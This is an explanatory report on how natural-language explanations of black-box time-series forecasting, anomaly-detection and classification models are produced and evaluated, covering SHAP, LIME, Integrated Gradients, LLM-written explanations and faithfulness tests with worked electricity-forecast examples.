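# Natural-language explanations of black-box time-series models: how they are produced and how they are evaluated

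## What is a natural-language explanation of a time-series model, and what would make it a good one?

A time series is a set of measurements in time order, such as a city's hourly electricity use or a patient's heart rate overnight. Models trained on past series predict how new ones will continue, but the most accurate models are often too complex for people to follow. A natural-language explanation is a short text, produced by software, that gives reasons for a model's output in ordinary sentences.

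The models in question mainly do forecasting, anomaly detection and event prediction. Forecasting means estimating the values that come next. In *$t_0$* (Meyer, Sole and colleagues, 2026), the model receives everything observed up to a cutoff time, plus anything already known about the future, such as a planned promotion, and returns values for a fixed number of steps ahead. Often it returns a range for each step, because someone who trades energy, for example, needs to know the worst plausible outcome as well as the expected one. Anomaly detection means flagging a series, or a stretch of one, that departs from the normal pattern. In *Towards transparent and data-driven fault detection in manufacturing* (2025), the series is the force a sensor records while a machine crimps a part. Event prediction means predicting which of several outcomes will follow a series. *TimeCAP* (Lee, Yu and colleagues,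 2025) gives the example of predicting whether it will rain the next day from hourly humidity and temperature.

Older forecasting methods were easier to interpret. Exponential smoothing builds a forecast from a trend, a seasonal pattern and an error term, each with parameters that an analyst can inspect. Meyer and colleagues point out that a neural network has no such prescribed components. Training determines which patterns matter and how they combine, and the result is stored in the network's parameters. The general-purpose forecasters they compare have between 2.4 million and 2.45 billion parameters.

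Publishing the parameters does not help much, because each one means little on its own. *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning* (Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues, 2022) compares two models that predict pupils' mathematics grades. One is a straight line with a slope of 0.77, so the predicted mathematics grade rises by 0.77 points for each extra point a pupil scores in Portuguese. The other is a three-layer neural network that uses all the available information about each pupil and cuts the mean squared error from 16.0 to 8.9. A large value for one of the network's parameters might raise the predicted grade, lower it or do nothing, depending on all the other parameters. Such a model is a black box, meaning that people can observe its output but cannot easily follow how it gets there from the input.

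### One forecast, explained three ways

Suppose a city used 51, 54, 57 and 60 gigawatt-hours (GWh) of electricity in the past four weeks, and a model forecasts 58 for next week. The model is far simpler than a real one, so that readers can check every statement about it. It starts from the average week, 50 GWh. It then adds 0.6 times the amount by which last week exceeded the average, and 0.4 times the amount by which the same week last year exceeded it. Last year's figure was 55, so the forecast is 50 + 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 5 = 58.

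A chart of this forecast shows a line that climbs for four weeks, then a dot slightly below the end of the line. The reader can see what the model predicts but has to guess why.

Attributions go further. An attribution is a number for how much one input raised or lowered the prediction. For a linear model like this one, a standard formula, which Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, give, multiplies the input's weight by its distance from the average:

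| Input | Value (GWh) | Average (GWh) | Weight | Attribution (GWh) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use last week | 60 | 50 | 0.6 | +6 |
| Use in the same week last year | 55 | 50 | 0.4 | +2 |

The same content fits into two sentences: "The model forecasts 58 GWh, 8 more than in an average week. High use last week accounts for 6 of the 8, and high use in the same week last year for the other 2." Readers can understand this without knowing what an attribution is, which is much of its appeal. *XForecast* (Aksu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) cites a study in which over 80% of participants preferred explanations that ChatGPT had put into natural language.

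### The data, the model and the world

Sentences also make it easy to shift between claims about the data, the model and the world. "Use rose for three weeks" is about the data, and anyone with the four numbers can check it. "Last week's value raised the forecast" is about the model. "A cold spell caused it" is about the world, and checking it requires weather records and some knowledge of how people heat their homes.

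A sentence can be true of one of these and false of another. In the explanation "the forecast is high because use has risen for three weeks", the rise is real, but the model uses only last week's figure and last year's. It would still forecast 58 whatever the figures for the other three weeks were. (A model that extended the rise would have forecast 63.) If the meter was faulty and the city really used 52 GWh last week, it would still be true that last week's recorded value raised the forecast, even though the high use never happened.

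The cold spell may well have raised last week's use and so affected the forecast indirectly, but the model has no temperature input. If meteorologists expect mild weather from Monday, the forecast stays at 58, while a reader who thought the model was using the cold spell would expect it to fall.

Real explanations mix the three. In an example from Aksu and colleagues, a language model writes that a forecast levels off, which can be read from the numbers, and adds that the series "may be reaching an equilibrium point", which is a guess about the process that produced the series. The explanation does not describe how the forecasting model produced its figures.

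An input's attribution depends on the method used to compute it. Chen and colleagues trained a linear model to predict death within five years from a person's age, income, blood pressure and waist measurement, and deliberately left out body mass index (BMI). A method that follows the model gave BMI no credit, while one that follows correlations in the data gave it some, because BMI is correlated with the inputs the model did use. Chen and colleagues defend both methods for different purposes. An applicant who has been refused a bank loan needs the method that follows the model, because only inputs the model uses can change its answer. A biologist looking for the genes behind a drug response may be better served by the method that follows the data. Putting attributions into words can mislead readers, because a sentence such as "BMI affected the prediction" doesn't show which method was used.

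Drawing conclusions about the world from a model is even harder. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) demonstrates this with simulated data, where the causes are known in advance. A linear model fitted the data very well and gave all five of its inputs weights of about the same size, roughly a third, even though three of them did not cause the outcome. Attributions become causal only under assumptions about how the data arose, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes these assumptions as "rarely stated and even more rarely satisfied".

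### Post-hoc and intrinsic explanations

How an explanation is produced affects which of these subjects it can reliably describe. A post-hoc explanation is made after the prediction by a process that had no part in making the prediction. Zhao, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretation of Time-Series Deep Models*, describe the usual arrangement, in which the method extracts information from a trained model without changing it. The attribution methods SHAP and LIME work this way, as does a language model that writes a paragraph about a finished forecast.

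An intrinsic explanation comes from the predicting model itself, but the term covers two quite different designs. In one, the explanation is a step that the prediction must pass through. *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction* (Jain et al., 2020) describes a system of this kind for classifying texts. One component picks out a snippet of the document, and a second component receives only that snippet and decides the label, so the second component cannot rely on the rest of the document. Concept models apply the same idea to quantities that people can name, such as "overheating" in a machine.

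In the other design, a large language model (LLM), a model trained on text that writes text in reply to a prompt, makes the prediction and writes a rationale alongside it. The whole series is still in the prompt, so the answer can depend on parts of it that the rationale leaves out. If the rationale comes after the answer, it cannot have influenced the answer. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, add that an LLM produces its reasons by the same process as its predictions, with no access to information about that process, so there is little reason to treat them as introspection.

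Only the pass-through design guarantees that the prediction depends on the explanation, because the data have no other way to reach the output. This guarantee covers what information reached the second component, but not how that component used it. It also no longer holds if a designer adds another route from the data to the output. In the simpler version of Lee and colleagues' system, one LLM summarises the series in words and a second predicts the event from the summary alone. In the fuller and more accurate version, the final answer is a weighted combination of the second LLM's prediction and that of a separate network that reads the raw series, so the summary no longer contains everything that went into the answer. De Felice, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, identify the same hazard, leakage, in concept models whose designers add a bypass to recover accuracy.

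### What counts as a good explanation

Researchers judge explanations by several standards, and much confusion comes from showing that an explanation meets one and claiming that it meets another. An explanation is factually correct if its claims about the data are true, faithful if it describes what determined the model's output, and plausible to the extent that a reader finds it convincing.

The classic statement of the difference between a convincing explanation and a faithful one is Jacovi and Goldberg's *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), which is about language-processing models. They give the example of a separate text generator trained on explanations people have written. It will produce text that people find convincing, but nothing in its training ties that text to the model it is supposed to explain. They conclude that human raters cannot measure faithfulness,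 since a person who already knew how the model worked would not need the explanation. They also warn that when designers call a model inherently interpretable, that claim should be tested like any other. Because every explanation simplifies, they want researchers to measure how faithful an explanation is instead of classing it as faithful or not.

*Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) offers a testable definition of faithfulness. An experimenter inserts a new factor into the input, and a faithful explanation should mention that factor if, and only if, it changed the decision. LLM rationales can do badly by this standard. When Gong and Jiang (2026) altered a factor in traffic-prediction problems in *TimeLitmus*, most models cited it in over 90% of cases, but their predictions supported the citation in fewer than 22%.

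Papers use these terms differently, which can mislead anyone comparing their results. *TSQueryBench* (2026), for instance, tests whether explanations are "numerically faithful", meaning true to the underlying data. That is factual correctness in this report's terms, and an explanation can be fully correct in this sense even if it doesn't mention the model.

Two more standards concern what the reader can do with an explanation. Simulatability is how well a reader can predict the model's output when given the explanation. Usefulness is whether the explanation helps people do their own task better, such as scheduling power stations or deciding whether to stop a production line.

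The electricity forecast shows that an explanation can meet one of these criteria and fail others. "The forecast is high because use has risen for three weeks" is plausible and correct about the data, but it is unfaithful to the model. It also fails on simulatability, because a reader who believed it would guess above 60 when the model's forecast is 58. A full printout of a neural forecaster's calculations would be perfectly faithful but no help to anyone. Aksu and colleagues point out that faithfulness does not imply simulatability, since people cannot interpret every faithful explanation.

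Jacovi and Goldberg describe how an unfaithful explanation could be useful. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon trust the sensible-looking highlights, and their decisions would improve, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the model works. Herrewijnen and colleagues hold that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation. The two positions are closer than they seem, because the highlights help users decide whether to believe a particular prediction but would mislead someone who wanted to know which word to change to get a different one.

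### Why time series are harder to explain

Most of these ideas were developed for text and images, where a reader can recognise the parts that an explanation points to. If an explanation highlights the word "dreadful" in a film review, anyone can see why a program rated the review as negative. A single point on a sensor curve is harder to interpret. *Towards transparent and data-driven fault detection in manufacturing* compares it to a single pixel, and an importance score attached to it means little to a factory operator. Pixels, however, together form a recognisable object such as a face or a car. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) on Time Series Data*, Rojat, Puget and colleagues (2021) observe that people understand a photograph or a text at once but are not used to reading information as a curve over time.

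*Software Frameworks for Explainable AI in Time Series Classification* (2026) gives the electrocardiogram, a trace of the heart's electrical activity, as one exception, because doctors can see well-defined medical patterns directly in it. De Felice and colleagues similarly write that a clinician can reason about the "onset of tachycardia" (an abnormally fast heartbeat) but may struggle with "timestep 47".

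For most series, someone has to compute meaningful units before an explanation can be written. The explainer that Aksu and colleagues built cuts a series wherever its slope changes and calculates the trend, seasonality, mean and standard deviation of each piece. An LLM then writes the explanation. The resulting sentences describe patterns that a reader can understand, but the forecaster may not have used those patterns, since a neural network doesn't have to work with trends and seasons.

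## How are a model's attributions turned into sentences?

For most post-hoc explanations, a program first runs the model on a series and records the output. An attribution method scores the inputs, and the program sorts the scores into a table. A template or an LLM then turns the table into text. The template or LLM usually has no access to the model, so the table is its only evidence of what the model did.

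Suppose a model forecasts how much electricity a household will use next week. Its baseline, the output it gives when it has no information about that week, is 200 kilowatt-hours (kWh). The attributions are +23 for last week's use, −15 for the time of year and +8 for a public holiday, so the forecast is 200 + 23 − 15 + 8 = 216 kWh. A correct explanation would be: "The model forecasts 216 kWh, 16 above its baseline. Last week's use raised the forecast by 23 and the holiday raised it by 8, while the time of year lowered it by 15." The sentences below sound just as natural but are all wrong.

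| Sentence | Fault |
|---|---|
| "Last week's use and the time of year both pushed the forecast up." | Wrong sign: the time of year lowered it by 15. |
| "The holiday is the main reason the forecast is above the baseline." | Wrong ranking: last week's use added almost three times as much. |
| "The forecast is higher because the family will be at home cooking over the holiday." | Invented cause: the model has no input about who is at home or what they do. |

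A program can catch a wrong sign or a wrong ranking by comparing the sentence with the table. An invented cause is harder to catch because it may well be true, like the cold spell in the city's forecast.

### How SHAP and LIME compute the numbers

SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, borrows a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players. Here the players are the inputs, and the winnings are the 16 kWh between the baseline and the forecast. Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Without Usefulness*, write the share of input *i* as

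$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[f(S\cup\{i\})-f(S)\bigr]$$

where *F* is the full set of inputs, *S* is any group of inputs that leaves out *i*, and *f*(*S*) is the model's output when it has only the inputs in *S*. The square bracket is the change in the output when *i* joins the group. The fraction is the proportion of all possible joining orders in which exactly the members of *S* come before *i*. A SHAP value is therefore the average change that an input makes when the inputs join one at a time in random order.

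The averaging matters when inputs interact. Suppose last week's use adds 20 kWh if the model doesn't have the holiday and 26 if it does. Each case occurs in half of the possible orders, so SHAP gives last week's use the average, 23. The holiday adds 5 kWh without last week's use and 11 with it, so its share is 8. The extra 6 kWh appears only when the model has both inputs, and SHAP splits it evenly between them. A reader of "the holiday raised the forecast by 8 kWh" can't tell that 3 of the 8 depended on last week's use.

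SHAP values add up to the difference between the baseline and the forecast, which makes them convenient to put into words. They are slow to compute, though, because the number of groups of inputs doubles with each added input. A week of hourly readings has 168 inputs and more than 10⁵⁰ groups. Practical versions either sample the groups or use the structure of a particular kind of model. TreeSHAP, for example, quickly computes exact values for models built from decision trees.

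LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2016, takes a different route. It makes many altered copies of the input, runs the model on each, and fits a much simpler model to the results. *From XAI to Stories* (2026), a comparison of 660 generated explanations, gives the objective as

$$\xi(x)=\arg\min_{g\in G}\;\mathcal{L}(f,g,\pi_x)+\Omega(g)$$

The term $\mathcal{L}$ measures how much the simple model *g* disagrees with the black box *f*, and $\pi_x$ gives the most weight to copies that are most like the original input *x*. The term $\Omega$ penalises a complicated *g*. The chosen *g* is usually a short linear formula whose coefficients are the explanation.

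These coefficients need different wording from SHAP values. If *g* takes the readings themselves as inputs, a coefficient of 0.4 means that each extra kWh last week would raise the forecast by about 0.4 kWh, not that last week contributed 0.4 kWh. The objective also doesn't require the coefficients to add up to the forecast, so a sentence can divide the forecast into shares using SHAP values but not LIME coefficients.

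### What stands in for a missing input

Both methods estimate what the model would have output without some of its inputs. Most models can't run with missing inputs, so the method has to replace them. *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (2023) compares the main options for replacement: a fixed value, values drawn from the rest of the data, and values drawn to be consistent with the remaining inputs.

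Replacing a removed value with zero is riskier in a time series than in text, because zero can be a real reading. In *Evaluation of Local Explanation Methods for Multivariate Time Series Forecasting*, Ozyegen, Ilic and Cevik (2020) note that a method that does this will treat any input that was already zero as having contributed nothing. They suggest using the average of the current window or of the whole dataset instead. Random noise is another option, but it can add peaks and slopes, which often affect a model's forecast.

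This choice makes a large difference in the city model from earlier, which gives last week's 60 GWh a weight of 0.6. Last week's use raised the forecast by 6 GWh compared with an average week of 50, by only 1.8 compared with the 57 of the week before, and by 36 compared with zero. All three figures are correct, so a sentence that gives one of them should also name the comparison. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) adds that a neutral, uninformative baseline may not exist.

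*Towards Interpretable Damage Detection based on Aerodynamic Pressure Measurements* (2026) explains a damage detector with Integrated Gradients, which adds up the model's sensitivity to each input along a straight path from a baseline to the real series. Engineers can choose the baseline to isolate the part of the signal they want explained. One baseline is zero throughout. Another keeps each sensor's fluctuations but removes its overall level, so the attributions reflect differences in level between sensors. A third replaces each sensor's signal with its mean, so the attributions reflect the fluctuations.

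Neighbouring readings are usually similar, which can also distort attributions. If a method replaces the 3 p.m. reading with a yearly average but keeps the 2 p.m. and 4 p.m. readings, it creates a sudden jump that may never have appeared in the training data. The method then counts the jump's effect on the model's output as the importance of the 3 p.m. reading. Conversely, if neighbouring readings carry the same information, removing any one of them may barely change the output, so each looks unimportant.

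Realistic replacements reduce the risk of impossible series. *Temporal Dependencies in Feature Importance for Time Series Predictions* (2021) trains a generator to replace removed values with plausible ones based on earlier observations. However, replacements that fit the remaining inputs can make an input seem important even if the model never uses it, as happened with body mass index in Chen and colleagues' experiment.

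*GRAIL* (Menadjiev, Shen and colleagues, 2026) shows that what replaces a removed part of the input can change which explanation method scores best. The paper's method divides a heartbeat into the waves that cardiologists name and regenerates a missing wave in a realistic shape. Each method was scored by how well its importance ranking matched the change in the model's output when each part was removed. On synthetic data with realistic replacements, the paper's method scored 0.872 and Integrated Gradients scored −0.288. With cruder replacements, the paper's method scored −0.184 and Integrated Gradients scored 0.568. A claim that one method is more faithful than another therefore means little unless it specifies how the testers removed the inputs.

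Menadjiev and colleagues also scored the influence of the patient's age and sex on the same scale as that of the waves, in a model that detects an enlarged left ventricle. Age was the most influential input in 62.5% of cases. If a sentence included this, a doctor would know how much the model relies on something other than the heartbeat.

### Attributions over readable features

Forecasting models rarely take inputs that people would want to read about in an explanation. *TsSHAP* (Raykar, Jati and colleagues, 2023) therefore explains a surrogate model that stands in for the forecaster. The method first builds a long record of what the forecaster predicted and when. It gives the forecaster the early part of the series to predict the next stretch, then adds a little more of the series and has it predict again, repeating this through the series.

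For each date, the program computes features that a person can understand, such as sales one week ago, sales in the same week last year, the highest value in the past six weeks, the month, and whether the day is a holiday. It then trains a surrogate model made of decision trees to predict the forecaster's output from these features. The surrogate is trained on the forecasts rather than actual sales because it is meant to imitate the forecaster, including its mistakes. TreeSHAP computes attributions for the surrogate. These can cover one date or a longer period, which suits questions such as why the forecast for the next four weeks is high.

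Raykar and colleagues checked the method on forecasters so simple that the right explanation was obvious. For a forecaster that repeats the value from 52 weeks earlier, the surrogate's main feature was sales 52 weeks earlier, and for one that averages the last six values, it was the six-week mean.

The attributions explain the surrogate rather than the forecaster, which is a weakness. Even for the six-value average, one of the simplest possible forecasters, the surrogate's forecasts differed from the forecaster's by an average of 10% and 12% on two series of jeans sales. The gap tended to be wider for more complex forecasters, which most need explaining. A sentence such as "a discount raised the forecast" strictly describes only the decision trees, and how far it applies to the forecaster depends on how closely their forecasts agree on that date.

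### Filling in a template

*TSXplain* (Munir, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2019) presented an early system that covered every step from a neural network to a written explanation. The network classifies each series as normal or anomalous, and the explainer runs only on those classified as anomalous. The authors chose fixed rules to generate the text because a second neural network would have added another black box.

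To find the influential points, the system computes the gradient of the output with respect to each input, which measures how sharply the output would change if that reading changed slightly. It keeps only the size of the gradient and scales it between 0 and 1. The text can therefore state that a reading mattered, but the score doesn't show whether the reading raised or lowered the output. The method also works badly when the network is extremely confident, so Munir and colleagues changed the model itself by adding a training penalty that discourages extreme confidence.

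A separate module describes the series using statistical features. Some describe single points, such as the highest spike or the lowest valley, and others describe the whole sequence. "Level shift" is the largest difference in mean between neighbouring blocks, and "lumpiness" measures how much the variance differs from block to block. Rules combine these features with the influential points. Novices are told which sensor and which part of the series stand out, and experts also get the feature values behind the description.

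The statistics describe the data, but the network may not have used them. Munir and colleagues therefore added a check in which the system removes the point that the explanation cites, fills the gap with a straight line and runs the network again. If the network's output changes to normal, the text reports high confidence in the explanation, and otherwise low confidence.

On 1,511 anomalies that the network had classified correctly, removing the exact point changed its classification in 73.0% of cases, and removing the two neighbouring points as well changed it in 87.3%. These results are good, but the test was easy because the dataset's designers had created every anomaly by inserting an out-of-place reading into an otherwise normal series. The authors caution that the test doesn't strongly imply causation. They also surveyed a few users, and they say the system's main limitation is that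 its rules and features don't transfer easily between tasks.

### Language models as writers

With an LLM, designers don't have to write new rules for each task. An LLM can also adapt the explanation to its reader and combine several numbers in one sentence. Designers still tend to give it numbers instead of charts. *An End-to-End Explainable AI Framework with Automated LLM-Based Natural Language Explanation Generation* (2026), which deals with energy systems, gives the LLM the type of model, the features ranked by SHAP value, whether each one raised or lowered the prediction, and reliability scores for the attributions.

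Lukassen and colleagues publish a complete example, so readers can check the generated text against the table of attributions. Their model forecasts weekly electricity use for a house near Paris from the previous seven weeks, the week of the year and the number of public holidays. For one week in November 2009, it forecast 175.4 kWh from a baseline of 177.4. The largest attributions were +24.0 for the week of the year, −13.5 for use six weeks earlier and −11.8 for use one week earlier. The researchers prompted the LLM GPT-4o with all nine attributions, the input values and the model's past errors, and asked for up to six bullet points that a lay reader could follow.

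GPT-4o copied the three figures and their signs correctly. It then wrote that seasonal factors raised the forecast "slightly", although the seasonal attribution was the largest of the nine. It also said that "decreases in recent usage" lowered the forecast, but usage had risen for four weeks in a row before falling in the last week. That week's figure of 184.7 kWh lowered the forecast even though it was above the average in the training data. The table doesn't show why, and GPT-4o supplied a reason of its own. GPT-4o suggested a margin of 25 kWh either way, but the household used 208.2 kWh, about 33 more than the forecast.

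*Generating Natural Language Explanations for Deep Time Series Classification Models* (Pourghasem, 2025) studied how such errors arise and how to prevent them, using the LLM Llama 3 70B. In the first task, which was artificial, each series had three channels of 80 steps, and the classifier had to detect whether the first channel contained a spike. Given all 240 attributions, the LLM named vague intervals when only one step mattered. When there was no spike, all the attributions were close to zero, but the LLM still described some as important. When the prompt asked for the three most influential points, the LLM listed exactly three, whether or not any point mattered.

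Giving the LLM a threshold below which values were negligible helped only partly. On ten series without a spike, Pourghasem rated the explanations 2.6 out of 5 for faithfulness to the attributions, and some described a value below the threshold as above it. A clustering program was then used to sort the attributions into strong, moderate and negligible, so that the LLM did not have to compare numbers. The prompt contained only the strong and moderate attributions, or a statement that there were none. With this change, all 20 explanations in the test scored 5.

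The second task was to recognise activities such as walking and lying down from a phone's motion sensors. When the prompt described the sensors, the explanations became more interesting, but the LLM began to treat the attributions as sensor measurements and infer movements from them. A high attribution shows only that a reading mattered to the classifier, not that the person moved sharply. As in the holiday example, the LLM invented a cause, here with plenty of general knowledge about how people walk to draw on. Explicitly instructing it not to infer sensor magnitudes or human motions stopped this.

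### Turning examples into rules

LLMs can also put prototypes into words. A prototype is a typical example of the series that a classifier assigns to a given class. Prototypes are easy to look at, but the viewer has to work out what distinguishes one group of curves from another. Martí-Pérez, Bontveit and colleagues use an LLM to do this in *LLMs as Verbal Translation Layer for TSC Explanations*.

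One program picks three prototypes for each class. The LLM GPT-5.1 receives them as line plots and writes a few short rules for each class. The program groups the prototypes by the labels the classifier assigned, so the rules describe the classifier's behaviour, including its errors. For the Chinatown dataset, GPT-5.1 wrote that one class starts close to zero and hardly varies early on, while the other starts higher and then drops.

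To test the rules, the researchers asked an LLM to predict the classifier's label for new series, using either the prototypes or the rules. The rules raised agreement with the classifier from 70% to 97% on the Chinatown dataset and from 38% to 92% on the UMD dataset. They made little difference on two harder datasets (67% against 70%, and 57% against 58%). The rules for these two datasets covered several regions of the curve and relied on words such as "often" and "tends to", which help little with a borderline series. For one of the two, repeated runs also produced noticeably different rules.

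Even the successful rules don't show how the classifier works. For Chinatown, the LLM saw six curves and found a difference between the groups, but the classifier may use either that difference or a correlated one. People can predict the classifier's output with a rule that agrees with it 97% of the time, but changing the early part of a series might still not change the label.

### When the attributions are wrong

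Careful prompting makes the text match the attribution table, but it can't correct a table that misdescribes the model. In Pourghasem's spike task, the right answer was known, so the attribution methods could be graded before any text was written. On a score where 1 is perfect, a version of Integrated Gradients reached 0.963 and DynaMask reached 0.005 for the same classifier. An LLM given DynaMask's numbers would have written equally fluent text, but about the wrong time steps.

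In *NVExplain*, Li, Ravikiran and Gautam (2026) ran a similar comparison for forecasting, where nobody knows the right answer in advance. They used MOMENT, a general-purpose forecaster, to predict 72 steps ahead, and each method ranked the 128 most recent readings, or lags, by importance. They then replaced the top-ranked lags with the dataset's average. A forecast step passed if its forecast changed by at least a minimum amount, and by clearly more than when they replaced random or low-ranked lags. The pass rate is the percentage of steps that passed.

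| Dataset | Random ranking | Attention | Integrated Gradients | TimeSHAP | Semantic flow | Semantic flow with readable surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETTh1 (electricity transformer) | 13.9 | 21.8 | 83.8 | 99.1 | 99.1 | 96.8 |
| Exchange rates | 17.3 | 13.3 | 83.8 | 67.6 | 88.9 | 59.9 |
| ILI (influenza-like illness) | 17.0 | 15.6 | 76.1 | 44.4 | 67.1 | 50.6 |
| Weather | 7.4 | 54.2 | 48.5 | 64.8 | 96.3 | 72.1 |

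Attention weights, which show how strongly a network draws on each earlier step, did worse than a random ranking on two of the four datasets, although they are convenient to use in explanations because many forecasters already compute them. TimeSHAP, an adaptation of SHAP to sequences, passed at almost every step on ETTh1 but at fewer than half of the steps on ILI, where Integrated Gradients did much better. A good result on one dataset is therefore weak evidence that a method will work on another, even with the same forecaster.

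Semantic flow, Li and colleagues' own method, measures how far the forecaster's internal representation moves as the input window slides forward, so it needs access to that representation. The last column of the table shows the results after adding a LIME-style step to make the explanation easier to read. The program creates altered series by reshuffling blocks and changing the strength of the cycles, which keeps them realistic, and then fits a short linear formula to the forecasts. This step made the explanations less faithful to the model, as with TsSHAP. The pass rate fell on all four datasets, by 29 points on exchange rates.

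The test covers only one forecaster. It fills gaps with an average, so the ranking of methods might change with a different replacement, as it did for Menadjiev and colleagues. It also doesn't check signs, so a method could pass on every step and still lead to a sentence that describes a reading as raising the forecast when it lowered it.

Oublal, Bouniot and colleagues (2026) argue in *TimeSAE* that many explanation methods work only on data similar to the model's training data. Masking part of a series can produce an input unlike anything in training, and the model's response to it may reveal little about its normal behaviour. An explainer trained on one dataset can also fail when conditions change, for example when it is applied to another country's electricity data.

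Their reply is to stop deleting time steps. They train a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each series as a combination of a few patterns, or concepts, from a large learned dictionary and then rebuilds the series from them. To test a concept, the program switches it off and rebuilds the series without it, which should give a realistic series instead of one with a hole. Training imposes several requirements:

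- The black box has to give nearly the same output for the rebuilt series as for the original.
- If the program mixes concepts from different series into a new combination, rebuilds a series from it and encodes that series again, it should recover the same concepts. This prepares the explainer for unfamiliar data.
- Changing the same concept in different series should affect the black box's output in similar ways.

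On one synthetic dataset, dropping the first requirement cut the faithfulness score by 38%, the second by 24%, and the third by 10%.

TimeSAE scored higher than the other methods both on familiar data and after a shift, but the evidence that it is less affected by the shift is mixed. When it moved from one electricity dataset to another, its faithfulness score barely fell, from 2.12 to 2.09, while the score of TimeX++, the closest method in the comparison, fell from 1.78 to 1.73. TimeSAE's agreement with reference explanations fell from 0.741 to 0.641, slightly more than that of TimeX++, which fell from 0.719 to 0.628. The faithfulness score may also favour TimeSAE, since it measures how much the output changes when TimeSAE's own decoder removes a concept.

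The learned concepts also need names before they can be used in sentences. Oublal and colleagues match them to human ideas in a separate step after training, using examples that people have labelled. If a concept gets the wrong name, the explanation will be wrong even if the concept did drive the forecast.

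## What can an explainer say if it sees only the data and the forecast?

Attribution methods need access to the model, which a customer who receives only the forecast doesn't have. Some post-hoc explainers therefore work without that access. They give an LLM the past values and the forecast, sometimes with news or economic figures, and the LLM writes an account of how the forecast follows from the data.

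Explanations written from only the data and the forecast can be rated about as highly as those that also use feature attributions. In one condition of *From XAI to Stories*, the LLM received a household electricity forecast, the input values and the model's past accuracy, but no attributions. LLM judges gave these explanations an average of 4.24 out of 5, against 4.28 for explanations that used SHAP or LIME. Only the score for relevance to experts was clearly lower. The judges did not lower the accuracy score when an explanation left out how the model worked, because their instructions were to check only the information the LLM had received.

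### From slopes to sentences

Aksu and colleagues wanted to test ways of scoring forecast explanations but had no existing system to generate them, so they built the XForecast explainer. They based it on a 1998 textbook by Rebecca Warner, which recommends describing a series by its basic statistics, trend, cycles and any irregularities in those cycles.

Suppose the series is 20, 30, 40, 50, 48, 46, 44. The program first cuts it where the slope changes, here after the 50. The cutting method comes from *T³* (Sharma, Brownstein and Ramakrishnan, 2021), a system for describing time series in words. The method fits straight lines to stretches of the series, starts a new piece when the error passes a threshold, and then joins neighbouring pieces with similar slopes.

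For each piece, the program fills in a template with the start and end points, mean, standard deviation, slope and length of any repeating cycle. In the example, the first piece has a mean of 35 and a slope of 10, and the second has a mean of 46 and a slope of −2. An LLM then answers three prompts in turn:

1. The first contains the filled-in templates and asks for a few sentences on the overall trend and cycles.
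2. The second adds the full series and asks for a summary of two or three sentences, with hints for anyone who has to forecast it.
3. The third adds the black box's forecast and asks for two or three sentences interpreting it in terms of trend, variability, seasonal pattern and "long-term memory". It forbids specific numbers.

If the model forecasts 43 and 42 for the next two steps, the explanation might be: "The forecast continues the recent decline at a gentler pace, with no return to the earlier rapid growth." A reader can check all of this against the seven past values and the two forecasts. It would be true whatever kind of model had produced the forecasts.

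The published explanations don't always stay within these limits. In one, the LLM wrote that the variability suggests "the forecaster expects the recent past volatility level to be maintained". In another, it inferred that the series' long-term memory "is influencing the near-term outlook". The phrase "long-term memory" came from the prompt, so it wasn't a discovery about the forecaster.

In another example, the forecaster was ARIMA, a classical statistical model, and it predicted a nearly flat line after a steep fall. The LLM described this as a stabilisation with low variability. In their own commentary, Aksu and colleagues explain the forecast by ARIMA's assumption that the data are stationary, which roughly means that they keep varying around a fixed level. The LLM could not have identified this assumption as relevant, because its prompts did not name the forecaster.

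However, the explainer did receive some information about the model. An appendix shows that the third prompt included a preliminary analysis from *ShapTime* (2023), a method based on Shapley values that scores the importance of different times in the series. The prompt also told the LLM not to mention specific data points, so it could pass on little of this information to the reader. Much of the text's value probably came from the forecasting hints, since even explanations of random forecasts usually brought a simulated reader closer to the real forecast than no explanation did.

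Putting statistics into fluent prose can also introduce errors. In a sample published by Sharma and colleagues, the figure 109,011.45 appears as both the average monthly value of US exports over seven years and the highest month on record.

### Adding evidence from outside the series

Professional analysts rarely explain a forecast from the shape of a curve alone. They also refer to interest rates, company earnings and wars. *Using LLMs for Explainable, Data-Driven Insight Generation from Time Series* (Mundhra, Sato dos Santos and Benedikt, 2026) automates this kind of explanation for one-week forecasts of the NASDAQ-100, an index of large companies listed on the Nasdaq stock exchange. The paper does not address the forecasting itself.

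Their system first uses an LLM to read past market reports and extract the factors that analysts usually discuss. Each factor has a name, a supporting quotation and attributes such as the expected direction of its effect. From one report, it extracted "Increased Job Hunting", a negative influence on the index, with a quotation about the 28.4% of people who had looked for work in the past four weeks. The system discards any factor without a quotation. It then groups similar factors. The group for "Increased Job Hunting" was "Unemployment Rate and Jobless Claims".

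To check that the factors were informative, the researchers gave a reasoning model the factors from one report and asked it to identify which of six reports they came from. They then repeated the test with different subsets of the attributes to find which were worth keeping.

Each group is then matched with current evidence, partly by hand because the matching requires knowledge of the field. The unemployment group is matched with the weekly unemployment rate and the number of new jobless claims. For a group called "Middle East Tensions", an LLM summarises the top ten news articles on the subject up to the report date. For the numerical series, a program separates trend from seasonal pattern at daily, weekly and monthly scales and writes the results as short text entries. The evidence is then put into a prompt with the index's history, its forecast and some sample reports.

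Mundhra and colleagues want verifiable evidence behind every claim, but their system enforces this more strictly for the old reports than for the new ones. They prompt the LLM to cite data points and sources when it writes a new report, but they also invite it to use "external data" beyond what it has received. The paper describes no step that matches each finished sentence to evidence.

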